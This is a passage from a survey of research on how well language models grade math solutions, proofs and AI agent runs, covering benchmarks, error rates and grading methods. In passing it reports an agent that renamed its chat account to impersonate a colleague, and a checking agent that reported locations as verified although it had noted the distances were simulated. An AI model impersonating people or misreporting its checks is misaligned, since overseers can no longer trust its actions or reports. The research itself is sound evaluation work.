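*Hard2Verify* is a harder benchmark, with 80 problems from olympiads held in 2024 or later. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its 200 solutions. Of these, 78.5% answer open-ended questions, so an evaluator usually can't just check a final answer. Experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in the solutions and found 780 of them wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only four of its 72 solutions entirely right.

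Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Jury* that these solutions average about 2,000 tokens, compared with about 760 for the olympiad problems in ProcessBench and 264 for its grade-school problems. A tenth of them exceed 3,900 tokens, and the longest has more than 12,000. A solution has only 9.3 steps on average, so a typical step is a dense paragraph of over 200 tokens.

The experts marked a step wrong if it relied on a result that the solution had not justified, or if it built on an earlier mistake. Under that rule, months 12 to 30 of the loan schedule would all be wrong, and an evaluator that checked only the arithmetic would miss all nineteen. The 780 wrong steps therefore amount to far fewer than 780 independent tests, because many of them depend on the same mistake.

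The table gives balanced F1 scores for the benchmark's three tasks. For the whole-solution task, a solution counts as correct only if every step is correct.

| Evaluator | Each step | Whole solution | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
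| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

All six models do best at judging whole solutions, partly because a model that wrongly objects to a sound step in a flawed solution is still scored as correct, as in the compounding-error calculation. Finding the first wrong step is hardest because a misplaced objection then counts as a failure.

The weaker evaluators fail mainly by accepting wrong steps. *Hard2Verify* reports balanced accuracy and balanced F1, which together determine how often each model accepts correct steps and rejects wrong ones. By this calculation, Llama 3.3 70B accepted about 98% of the correct steps and rejected about 10% of the wrong ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 97% and rejected about 44%. When asked to find the first error, Llama named the right step in only about 1% of the flawed solutions, although its balanced F1 on ProcessBench is 58.

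Many of the accepted errors are gaps in an argument. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. The evaluator, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step without comment.

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed differently, by reporting an error in nearly half of the solutions that the experts considered flawless. We can infer this because its balanced accuracy and balanced F1 on the first-error task are identical, which is only possible if the two rates they average were equal, at about 52%. When the instructions asked for a verdict on every step, and the researchers took the first rejected step as the answer, its balanced F1 rose from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's rose from 69.7 to 75.7. The change lowered the scores of several weaker models.

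Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, call these two failures under-critical and over-critical verification. In their examples from Qwen3-8B, a small model, the under-critical evaluator repeated a wrong sum instead of recalculating it, and the over-critical one objected to which side of a rectangle the solution called its length. Adjusting the model's internal activity made it stricter or more lenient, but a uniform adjustment reduced one failure and made the other more common.

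### Newer scores and repeated readings

In the newest results, Wang and colleagues scored several 2026 models on judging each step. With the original Hard2Verify instructions, GPT-5.4 reached a balanced F1 of 85.3, about the same as GPT-5. With Wang and colleagues' own instructions, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5.

Gemini scored lower here than Gemini 2.5 Pro had (83.1), more likely because the instructions changed than because the model got worse. Wang and colleagues told evaluators to report only defects that they could describe specifically, which discourages weaker objections. They compared the two sets of instructions only on GPT-5.4, which scored 1.4 points lower with theirs. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 65.4 in their study and 74.6 in the original one, so the drop is probably much larger for some models. Claude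 and Gemini might therefore have scored higher with the original instructions.

The same study shows that a single reading misses many errors that another reading by the same model would catch. Three readings by GPT-OSS-120B each found between 52% and 55% of the wrong steps. Flagging every step that at least one reading had flagged raised this to 74%, while the share of flagged steps that were false alarms rose only slightly. If each reading had missed errors at random, the three together would have found about 90%. Some misses are therefore due to chance, but a substantial share are errors that the model tends to overlook every time.

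Majority voting gave no such benefit. It found 52% of the wrong steps, no more than a single reading did, because two readings often flagged different steps. In *Hard2Verify*, too, majority votes over as many as 16 quick readings by GPT-OSS-20B did not meaningfully improve on a single reading. Longer reasoning did help there, raising GPT-OSS-120B's balanced F1 for judging each step from 61.5 at low effort to 74.6 at high effort.

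In their main method, Wang and colleagues had the three readers debate their findings under a moderator. This method reached a balanced F1 of 82.3, compared with 80.2 for pooling the readers' flags without debate, so most of the gain over a single reader came from pooling. The debate cost about a sixth as much as one reading by Claude Opus 4.6.

Results were much weaker on DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long reasoning records from models such as DeepSeek-R1, in which annotators marked faulty sections. GPT-5.4 flagged about 62% of the marked sections but also about 39% of the unmarked ones, for a balanced F1 of 61.8. Part of the shortfall may come from the labels, because annotators marked sections they considered useless as well as sections containing errors.

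In another test, a panel of four open-weight models judged 1,920 solutions to problems from AIME 2026, a competition with whole-number answers. The solutions averaged over 150 short steps. The panel reported at least one defect it judged real in 97% of the solutions with wrong answers, but also in 33% of those with right answers. Some of the flagged solutions with right answers may contain errors that did not affect the answer, but without expert labels, the share that were false alarms is unknown.

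### Harder problems and the rejection of correct answers

The main evidence on difficulty comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used 15 models (GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters) both to solve problems and to check the solutions. There were 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 questions testing reasoning in ordinary language. Each model attempted each problem 64 times. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate over all 15 models, and sorted the problems by difficulty into four equal groups. The models then judged a sample of the solutions, half correct and half incorrect where possible, without seeing the right answer.

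The share of correct solutions that evaluators accepted (TPR) rose steadily from the hardest group of problems to the easiest, while the share of incorrect solutions they rejected (TNR) showed no consistent trend. The pattern held in all three subject areas and with differently worded instructions.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop in the TPR to the fact that many evaluators solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem, the evaluator's own answer is more often wrong, which leads it to reject correct solutions. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 mini look for mistakes in the solutions that GPT-4o worked out while judging. It found mistakes in 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections in the hard group, and the share increased with difficulty. This makes faulty solving a large cause of false rejections, but GPT-4.1 mini found no such mistake in about 60% of those in the hard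 group.

A simple calculation shows why solving and comparing would leave the TNR largely intact. Suppose a question has k possible answers, the evaluator solves it correctly with probability s, and all wrong answers are equally likely. If the evaluator accepts a solution only when the two answers match, then

TPR = s and TNR = 1 − (1 − s)/(k − 1)

With ten possible answers, when s falls from 90% to 30%, the TPR also falls from 90% to 30%, but the TNR falls only from 99% to 92%. The TNR stays high because when the evaluator and solver are both wrong, their answers usually differ, so the evaluator still rejects the solver's answer. With three possible answers, their wrong answers match more often, and an evaluator that never solves the problem would have a TPR of 0 and a TNR of 50%. Zhou and colleagues use this case to explain why evaluators did worse than guessing on the hardest reasoning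 questions in their study, some of which have only three options.

How often evaluators reject incorrect solutions (their TNR) depends heavily on which model wrote them. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the incorrect maths solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3 32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make basic arithmetic errors, whereas strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. *Hard2Verify* similarly found that all three evaluators it compared caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of its three solvers.

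The 15 models in the study answered without extended reasoning, which limits how far its main finding applies. When Zhou and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models in reasoning mode, the TPR followed the same pattern, but the TNR also fell as problems became harder. Difficulty may therefore affect both rates for the reasoning models now used for much of this work.

Second, the labels depend only on the final answer, so an evaluator that rejects a right answer because the argument is faulty is marked wrong. Wu and colleagues estimated that about 7% of the solutions in one large training set, all with verified final answers, had flawed reasoning. If such solutions are more common on hard problems, which seems likely, they account for some of the measured fall in the TPR.

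### Whether an evaluator can grade what it cannot solve

According to Zhou and colleagues, *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) found that an evaluator's performance changes significantly with whether it can answer the question itself. In Zhou and colleagues' own results, this relationship depended on difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, a model's accuracy as an evaluator rose almost linearly with its success at solving, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard maths problems, the link largely disappeared. Qwen3 32B solved about 60% of one group of these problems and Qwen2.5 72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% when checking solutions.

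Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 32B both solved nearly all of the easiest maths problems, but their balanced accuracy in checking solutions differed by about 10 points. Evidently, being able to solve a problem was not enough to find the flaw in someone else's attempt.

Proofs are harder to check because often there is no final answer to compare. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) built ProofBench from 145 competition problems and 435 proofs by three models. Five experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7. More than one expert graded 40% of the proofs, and the researchers required at least 90% agreement on those. Most proofs were poor, with a median grade of 1.

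Each evaluator graded the proofs under four conditions: with only general instructions, with a reference solution, with a marking scheme (a list of the steps that earn or lose points), and with both the solution and the scheme. The table gives the average distance from the experts' grade, in points, with the average signed difference in brackets. A positive signed difference means the evaluator was too generous on average.

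| Evaluator | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

The marking scheme helped every evaluator much more than the reference solution did. Adding the reference to the scheme improved only o3, and by less than the margin of error. The other three did slightly to clearly worse with both than with the scheme alone, and they graded more generously. A reference solution shows one complete argument but not how much a partial or different argument is worth, which may be why it adds so little.

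Without help, all the evaluators were too generous. This is the opposite of the false rejections in *Variation in Verification*, probably because of whether the evaluator has its own answer to compare with the solution. An evaluator that gets a numerical answer wrong has a concrete reason to reject a correct solution. But if it can't prove a theorem, it has no proof of its own to compare, and a fluent argument may persuade it. On one Putnam competition problem, o3 without help gave a proof full marks. With the reference and scheme, it found that a key inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point.

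Ma and colleagues tested this by comparing o3's grades with and without help. On problems that o3 could not solve well, the grades without help were 1.4 points higher on average. On problems it could solve, they were 0.9 points lower. However, problems that o3 can't solve also tend to get worse proofs, and any error in grading a proof that deserves 0 makes the grade too high. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that o3 graded generously because it couldn't solve the problems.

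### Improving proof graders

ProofGrader, the evaluator that Ma and colleagues recommend, takes the median of five grades from o3, which is given both the reference solution and the marking scheme. Its grades differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average and were within one point 78% of the time. The researchers then used it to pick the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Its choices averaged 4.14 points by human grading, against 4.62 for the best possible choices and 2.48 for a version that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect. That version did so badly because it could not rank proofs with the same label.

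ProofGrader used the same marking schemes as the human graders, an advantage that an evaluator in ordinary use may lack. Its accuracy fell when the researchers replaced those schemes with newly generated ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the original schemes from the reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable.

*Rethinking LLM Judges* examined how an evaluator should reason, using five models and two sets of human-graded competition solutions. Letting the models reason freely before grading often made their grades less consistent and did not significantly change their agreement with the human grades, while having them reason in a prescribed structure often improved that agreement. The most consistently successful method was a single prompt telling the model to compare the student's solution with a reference answer, which gave the best correlation for three of the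 five models. More elaborate procedures, such as debates between models, did worse.

Written steps helped a lot in the controlled tests, where each calculation used the value written before it. An evaluator reasoning freely about a proof can write pages without checking every step, which may explain the different result here. GPT-5 and Gemini did better on *Hard2Verify* when they had to judge each step in turn, which is consistent with this explanation. Ma and colleagues found that a prescribed procedure suits some models better than others. Listing errors before grading reduced o4-mini's average error from 1.37 to 1.25 points but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.07.

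How strong the model must be depends on how fine the grades are. Ma and colleagues found that for 0-to-7 grades, the choice of model mattered more than the context or instructions. Cheap models did well in Grayzel's tests on IMO-GradingBench, but they had a reference and only had to pass or fail each proof.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA olympiad and inserted errors, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, that should lower the grade by a known number of points. Two experts graded the resulting 48 proofs. Their grades were identical for 58% of the proofs and within one point for 85%. Their quadratic weighted kappa, which gives large disagreements more weight than small ones, was 0.76. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the expert grades that well.

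The same study contains an exception to the finding that elaborate procedures aren't worth the effort. In its MABGrader method, a model writes a defence of each possible grade and then repeatedly rates how fair the defences are, rating the promising or uncertain ones more often. This improved weighted kappa by 26% over ProofGrader and reduced grading error by 14%.

### University and research mathematics

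The evidence on more advanced mathematics is mixed. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) contains over 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, and seven models graded them with rubrics that the experts had refined.

At least four of the seven models graded too generously. Claude Opus 4.5's grades averaged up to 0.18 higher than the experts', and Llama 4 Maverick's up to 0.36 higher. Llama passed 90% of the proofs, while the experts passed 68%. So a detailed rubric doesn't always remove this generosity, although the marking schemes in ProofBench largely did for the stronger models.

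*LemmaBench* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about grading research-level mathematics. The researchers took statements from newly posted research papers, asked models to prove them and used a language model to judge the proofs. Mathematicians who reviewed the judge's verdicts found them reliable, both on whether a statement made sense on its own and on whether a proof was valid. The researchers call their results preliminary because they had a few hundred problems and about a dozen reviewers. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that grading gets steadily worse as the mathematics gets more advanced.

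### What difficulty brings with it

None of these benchmarks measures how much of an evaluator's failure comes from the number of steps. In ProcessBench, solutions average 264 tokens on grade-school problems, 510 on ordinary competition problems and about 760 on olympiad problems. A lower score on the olympiad problems could therefore result from harder mathematics, longer text or subtler errors.

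Hard2Verify differs from ProcessBench in even more ways: its solutions are longer, its solvers are stronger, its problems are more open-ended and its marking is stricter. Any of these could explain why Llama 3.3 70B's score on the first-error task fell from 58 on ProcessBench to 2.5 on Hard2Verify. Results on OPV-Bench suggest that length is not the whole explanation, because its solutions were also much harder to check than those in ProcessBench, even after a model had removed the dead ends.

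*Variation in Verification* separates the difficulty of a problem from the strength of the solver, but not from the length of the solution. It measures difficulty by how often models fail, and they may fail because a problem needs one unusual idea or because it needs forty routine calculations. Its maths problems include a set of long arithmetic exercises, but the main results pool these with all the other problems.

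Researchers could separate these causes by inserting the same mistake into a short and a long version of one solution, or by moving it further from the step that depends on it. Ospanov and colleagues inserted errors to vary the grade that a proof deserved. *Hard2Verify* objects that inserted errors may not resemble those that models make on their own.

The loan schedule has about three times as many steps as the average Hard2Verify solution, but each step in the schedule can be checked with a little arithmetic and the right earlier balance. GPT-5's score of about 70 for finding the first wrong step in olympiad solutions could therefore be too low or too high an estimate of how often it would find the mistake in month 12.

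## Grading the runs of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that acts through software. It calls programs, clicks buttons, reads the results and decides what to do next. The record of these actions and their results is called its trajectory. Suppose an agent has to produce the thirty-month loan schedule by itself, which means opening the customer's account, reading the interest rates and late fees, filling in a spreadsheet and emailing it to the customer. If at step 4 it opens the account of another customer with the same surname, every later step can look correct, but the customer will receive a schedule for somebody else's loan.

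To judge step 15 of this run, an evaluator must consider what happened at step 4, just as it needs the balance of month 11 to check month 12. It must also work out which actions depend on earlier ones. The agent must read the rates before it calculates the schedule, but it can read the rates and the fees in either order. An agent can often complete a task in several ways, so a recording of one successful run is a less reliable reference than the correct balance of a loan. In ordinary use, the evaluator usually has no such recording, only the request, the available tools and the agent's actions.

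### Plans of two to five tool calls

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested evaluators on 3,808 artificial business tasks, such as working out whether a cloud computing bill will exceed its budget. Each task offers 8 to 19 tools, and the correct plan calls two to five of them. Five models wrote plans for the tasks: SmolLM3 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4. Nobody ran the plans, so the evaluators saw the intended calls but no results.

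The tasks have six dependency shapes. A linear task is a chain of calls. A fan-out task splits into parallel branches, a fan-in task combines the results of several calls, and a diamond does both. Of the other two shapes, one contains an optional extra call and the other contains something like a loop. Each request comes in three levels of difficulty. The harder versions are vaguer about names, numbers or the actions wanted, but the correct plan stays the same.

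Six evaluators graded every plan twice, once with the correct plan as a reference and once without: GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. They gave 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of four qualities: the choice of tools, the names of the arguments (the inputs to each call), the order of the calls and the coverage of the request. A program scored the same qualities by comparing the plan with the reference. If the program's score is p and the evaluator's is e, their agreement is

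1 − |p − e|

averaged over the four qualities and all the plans.

The evaluators were instructed to ignore argument values, so a plan to look up the wrong customer could get full marks. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well evaluators notice such errors.

Agreement was lower on hard requests than on easy ones for all 30 pairs of plan writer and evaluator, with or without the reference. Averaged over the pairs, it fell from 88.9% to 80.9% with the reference and from 90.5% to 78.6% without it, a drop about one and a half times as large. Verma and colleagues conclude that, without a reference, agreement on hard requests has a ceiling of 77% to 82% for all six evaluators, whatever their size.

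In the detailed results, agreement depends mainly on which model wrote the plans, so there is no single ceiling. For plans written by the same model, the six evaluators' agreement levels are within about four points of each other. The table gives the results for hard requests and includes, as a baseline, a hypothetical evaluator that gives every plan full marks. For this evaluator e is always 1, so agreement equals p, and the baseline is the average score that the program gave the plans.

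| Model that wrote the plans | Full marks for every plan | Six evaluators, no reference | Six evaluators, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% | 73.4–77.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% | 77.6–81.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% | 78.7–84.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% | 78.1–84.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% | 82.2–87.5% |

On Llama 3.3 70B's plans, the evaluators without a reference did no better than the full-marks baseline, and on Qwen3 32B's they beat it by less than two points. Differences this small may come from the choice of weights for the six shapes, which can shift the averages by up to 1.5 points. The instructions encouraged generous grading by telling the evaluators to award 1 unless they found a clear violation. Without the reference, any two evaluators gave the same score 93% of the time on average, which Verma and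 colleagues attribute to this instruction and not to genuine consensus. Prometheus-2, a model trained for evaluation, scored below the full-marks baseline on all five writers' plans.

The baseline also explains most of the decline in the evaluators' agreement on harder requests. The baseline falls by about 13 points, from 88.9% on easy requests to 75.5% on hard ones, because models write worse plans when the request is vague. The evaluators' agreement fell by less, so they did slightly better relative to the baseline on hard requests. The decline is therefore weak evidence that hard requests are more difficult to grade. It also doesn't show how the number of steps affects grading, because the correct plans stayed the same length.

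Some plans counted as errors on hard requests may be fair readings of a vague request, even though they depart from the reference. Three models checked a sample of 198 tasks, and all three agreed in only 77% of cases that the hard request still called for the same tools.

Comparing dependency shapes comes closer to testing whether evaluators can follow the links between calls. With the reference, average agreement was 93% on fan-out tasks and between 84% and 87% on the other five shapes. Verma and colleagues suggest that an evaluator can check each branch of a fan-out separately, but must track dependencies across branches in a fan-in or a loop. However, agreement on linear tasks (85%) was almost as low as on fan-in tasks (84%), so a plan that combines several results does not seem much harder to check than a simple chain. The study also does not report how good the plans were for each shape,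 so agreement may be higher on fan-out tasks only because the models wrote better plans for them.

### When the reference or the instructions change

In the proof-grading tests by Ma and colleagues, a reference solution helped every evaluator when it was the only aid. Here, a reference lowered average agreement for two of the six evaluators, by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly because they graded the order of the calls less accurately. In one example, the first call of a plan needed a predicted trend that no earlier call had produced. Gemini identified this problem without the reference, but with it, Gemini wrote that the plan's two calls were independent and could run in any order.

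To find out what caused this, Verma and colleagues replaced the reference with one from a different task of the same shape. Gemini's agreement on hard requests was 78.9% with this wrong reference, the same as with the right one and 5.7 points lower than with none. If Gemini had been comparing the plans with the reference, its agreement would have collapsed, because hardly any plans would have matched the wrong one. Having a reference at all, right or wrong, seems to have changed how Gemini graded. The size of the effect is uncertain because, in the study's main results, Gemini's agreement was 82.2% on the same writer's hard plans with the right reference.

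Some disagreements come from a flaw in the program, which compares the order of calls position by position. In one fan-in task, Llama 3.3 70B swapped two calls that did not depend on each other. The program scored the order 0.33, while QwQ-32B gave it a more sensible 1. Human annotators reviewed the program's scores for 120 hard plans and accepted 93% of them, but they saw the scores before deciding, and only one person reviewed each plan.

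Turning off QwQ-32B's written reasoning changed its agreement by at most 0.3 points in 24 comparisons. Written steps made a large difference in the controlled tests, where the models had to carry values through a sequence of updates. In this study, the evaluator had a handful of calls to read, no values to check and an instruction to prefer full marks. Varying the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changed the average agreement of the two models tested by at most 0.6 points. Individual verdicts may still have changed from one run to the next, but the study did not measure this.

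The wording of the instructions mattered more. A structured prompt with rules for each score raised Qwen3 32B's agreement on Llama 3.3 70B's plans by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form request for the same four scores. When QwQ-32B graded SmolLM3's plans, the gain was 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but the free-form prompt did 0.8 points better on hard ones. The structured prompt also tells the evaluator to ignore argument values and advises it to prefer full marks, so its advantage may come from telling the evaluator what the program counts rather than from its structure.

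In a further test on hard requests without a reference, Verma and colleagues changed the default score from 1 to 0.5. Agreement rose by 5.6 points on SmolLM3's plans and 4.1 on Llama 3.1 8B's, but by at most 1 point for the other three writers. They take the small gains as evidence that the difficulty of the task limits agreement for capable writers. For Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, a simpler explanation is that a default of 1 lowers agreement only slightly when most plans deserve nearly full marks. This does not explain the small gain for GPT-5.4, whose plans the program scored lower than Llama 3.1 8B's. Perhaps the evaluators could not tell from the request what the program would penalize in them.

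### Long runs on computers and phones

A finished run contains evidence that a plan lacks, such as a screenshot of the saved file. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well evaluators use this evidence on 305 desktop tasks. One task is to produce a quarterly business review with a spreadsheet, a report and a presentation that share the same figures. The runs average 55 steps, and the longest has 149. The researchers divided each task into an average of 9.2 subgoals and kept only tasks in which later subgoals depend on earlier ones.

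For each step, human annotators and LLM evaluators recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether it was feasible, whether the step made progress toward it and whether the step completed it. Each evaluator received the whole run in one request, with a screenshot, the agent's reasoning and its action for each step. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests of this size, so the results cover a single model family.

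The table compares Sol, the largest of these models, with a second human who labelled the same runs independently. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 for "yes" labels and the F1 for "no" labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

| Label for each step | Second human | Sol, maximum reasoning | Sol, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal pursued | 98.4 | 97.0 | 94.5 |
| Subgoal feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 | 67.5 |
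| Progress made | 94.1 | 74.7 | 69.5 |
| Subgoal completed | 97.6 | 94.3 | 67.8 |

Each label is scored only where the label above it was correct, so the high completion score excludes many of the steps that the evaluator misread. A fairer measure is the share of subgoals whose final status (completed or not) the evaluator got right over the whole run. On this measure, Sol with maximum reasoning scored 94.1%, close to the second human's 95.6%. This is good evidence that an evaluator can follow a long run when it has a list of milestones.

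Sol had considerable help with this, because it received an ordered list of subgoals that people had checked and a rule that each step could only continue the current subgoal or move on to the next one. In ordinary use, an evaluator would have to identify the subgoals itself.

Judging feasibility was the main weakness. A subgoal is infeasible if, for example, it requires a menu option that does not exist. Humans marked 15.3% of steps as pursuing an infeasible subgoal, while Sol with maximum reasoning marked only 5.1%. Even if Sol was right about every step it marked, it recognised no more than a third of the infeasible ones. The researchers suggest that feasibility is subjective, because a missing option might be in a menu the agent has not opened. However, two independent human labellers agreed on feasibility with a kappa of 0.85, so subjectivity can explain only part of the gap. When an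 agent fails repeatedly, an evaluator has to decide whether the agent is doing something wrong or the task is impossible, and an evaluator that does not know the software may not be able to tell from screenshots.

More reasoning made Sol's feasibility judgments worse but improved its tracking of subgoals. It got the final status of 83.8% of subgoals right with no reasoning and 94.1% with maximum reasoning. In *AgentJudgeBench*, reasoning made no difference. This contrast would be expected if written reasoning helps mainly when there is a lot to keep track of.

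When Wang, Zhang and colleagues use Sol to compare agents, they count a task as a success only if the agent completes every feasible subgoal, and they take feasibility from the human labels. Using the human labels avoids the evaluator's main weakness, but requiring every subgoal makes small errors add up. If errors on subgoals were independent, an evaluator with 94.1% accuracy would judge every subgoal correctly in only 58% of tasks with nine subgoals, and the second human would do so in 67%. The true figures are probably higher because errors tend to cluster, and one misjudged subgoal does not change the verdict on a task that failed for another reason. The study does not report how often the evaluator and the humans agreed on whether a whole task succeeded. Grading a run with Sol cost about $0.82, while annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task.

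*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on overall success directly. Its tasks run on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. In one task, the agent has to find a restaurant order, the matching charge in a banking app and the emailed receipt, and then note any difference in price. GPT-5.4 Mini read each run of up to 50 steps, with a rubric of about eight criteria, and decided whether the agent had succeeded.

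On 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator agreed with human annotators 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. The reported errors imply that it accepted roughly 83% of the runs that people passed and rejected about 92% of those that people failed. On individual criteria, its kappa was 0.69. It made no mistakes when judging whether the agent had tapped or selected something, but about 15% of its judgments on whether the agent had reported the right information were wrong.

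Agreement was about as high on longer or more complicated tasks as on simpler ones. It was 88% on single-app tasks, 91% on tasks spanning several apps and 86% on tasks where the agent had to infer the user's habits from personal data. Opus typically took about 16 steps on single-app tasks and 38 or 39 on the other two kinds. Each group contains only 26 to 58 runs, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but a steep decline with length would probably have shown up.

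Agreement was lower on runs by other agents, with a kappa of 0.49 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.60 for GPT-5.4 Mini, though each figure comes from only 32 runs. Larger evaluators did not do better. On the Opus runs, the full-sized GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.51, the lowest of six evaluators. It rejected 27 runs that people had passed and accepted only one that they had failed. This is a clear case of the over-critical grading that Zhou and colleagues described for maths solutions.

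Jang and colleagues also tried grading each screenshot separately and counting a criterion as met if any one screenshot seemed to meet it. The kappa for overall success fell to 0.61, and the number of criteria wrongly accepted rose from 79 to 188. The method is too lenient because each extra screenshot is another chance to accept a criterion wrongly, so even small error rates add up. In *Hard2Verify*, asking for a verdict on every step helped the strongest models, but they could still see the whole solution while judging each step.

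### Finding the step that went wrong

An evaluator can often tell from the end of a run whether it succeeded. If the phone shows a confirmed reservation for the right restaurant, date and time, the evaluator has little need to check the taps that led there. If the loan email names the wrong customer, the evaluator can reject it just as quickly. Finding where the run went wrong is harder, because the evaluator has to trace the wrong name back through the spreadsheet to step 4 and decide whether correcting that step would have made the run succeed. Guessing also helps much less than it does with pass-or-fail verdicts, where a coin toss is right half the time, because a random guess finds the faulty step in a 55-step run less than 2% of the time.

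Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Anyone reading only the end of the run would see that the agent never obtained the code, but would miss the two much earlier actions that explain why.

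Who&When, published in 2025, was an early attempt to test whether evaluators can find such causes. It is a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, human annotators identified the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude read 88 of these runs in full and record the earliest fault that led to the failure. Claude chose the same step as the human label in 45% of the runs and came within one step in 59%. It came within one step in 45% of the longer runs (median 33 steps) and 66% of the shorter ones (median 9 steps).

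Claude was looking for something slightly different from the labelled step, so these figures do not measure how accurately it can find that step. In 37 of the 88 runs it chose an earlier step, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption behind the labelled step. In the loan example, one grader might name step 4, where the agent opened the wrong account, and another might name an earlier decision to search by surname alone. Nobody checked Claude's records against a human reading, so some of the differences may be Claude's mistakes. Still, a benchmark that accepts only one step as correct will probably mark some defensible answers wrong. A failure can also have more than one cause. In 26 of the 95 failed runs that Claude examined in total, it found a second, independent fault by the agents that contributed to the failure.

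Errors in the Who&When runs tended to occur early, at a median of 18% of the way through. An evaluator that looks for the error near the visible failure will therefore often pick too late a step. The evidence it needs is usually in the record. In 68 of the 95 runs, Claude found that information contradicting the error had appeared before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In one case, an agent responsible for checking noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the locations as verified.

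Wang, Wen and colleagues found a further problem with the Who&When labels by searching the raw files. In 26 of the 58 longer runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and ended the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The blocked request came from the agent coordinating the team, but the labels attribute the failure to a different agent in 21 of the 25 runs. The labelled mistakes may be real too, but an evaluator that correctly named the blocked request as the reason for the final answer would get no credit.

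Planting errors avoids disputes about labels, because the researcher knows where each error is. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines nine ways to damage a correct run, such as changing the value of an argument, swapping one tool for another, inserting a call to an invented tool, removing a step or altering a tool's result. The evaluator sees both runs together and has to prefer the original, but does not have to locate the error. KC reports no results for these tests, only scores for a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, comparing ordinary text answers. In English, it preferred the undamaged answer 81.5% of the time, but gave the same verdict for only 63% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped.

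The wrong-argument test would be a useful addition to *AgentJudgeBench*, whose evaluators had to ignore argument values. However, a planted error can be easier to notice than a natural one. If a researcher changes the account number at step 4 and leaves the rest of the run unchanged, the later steps still show the right customer's loan and contradict the change. In a real run, everything after step 4 would agree with the wrong account. A more realistic test would plant the error while the agent is still working and let the agent continue.

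## Grading many criteria or long documents at once

A developer with a long rubric can send the evaluator all the criteria in one call or make a separate call for each criterion. One call is cheaper, but separate calls let the evaluator judge one criterion at a time, much as step-level checking has it judge a proof one step at a time.

### One call or one call per criterion

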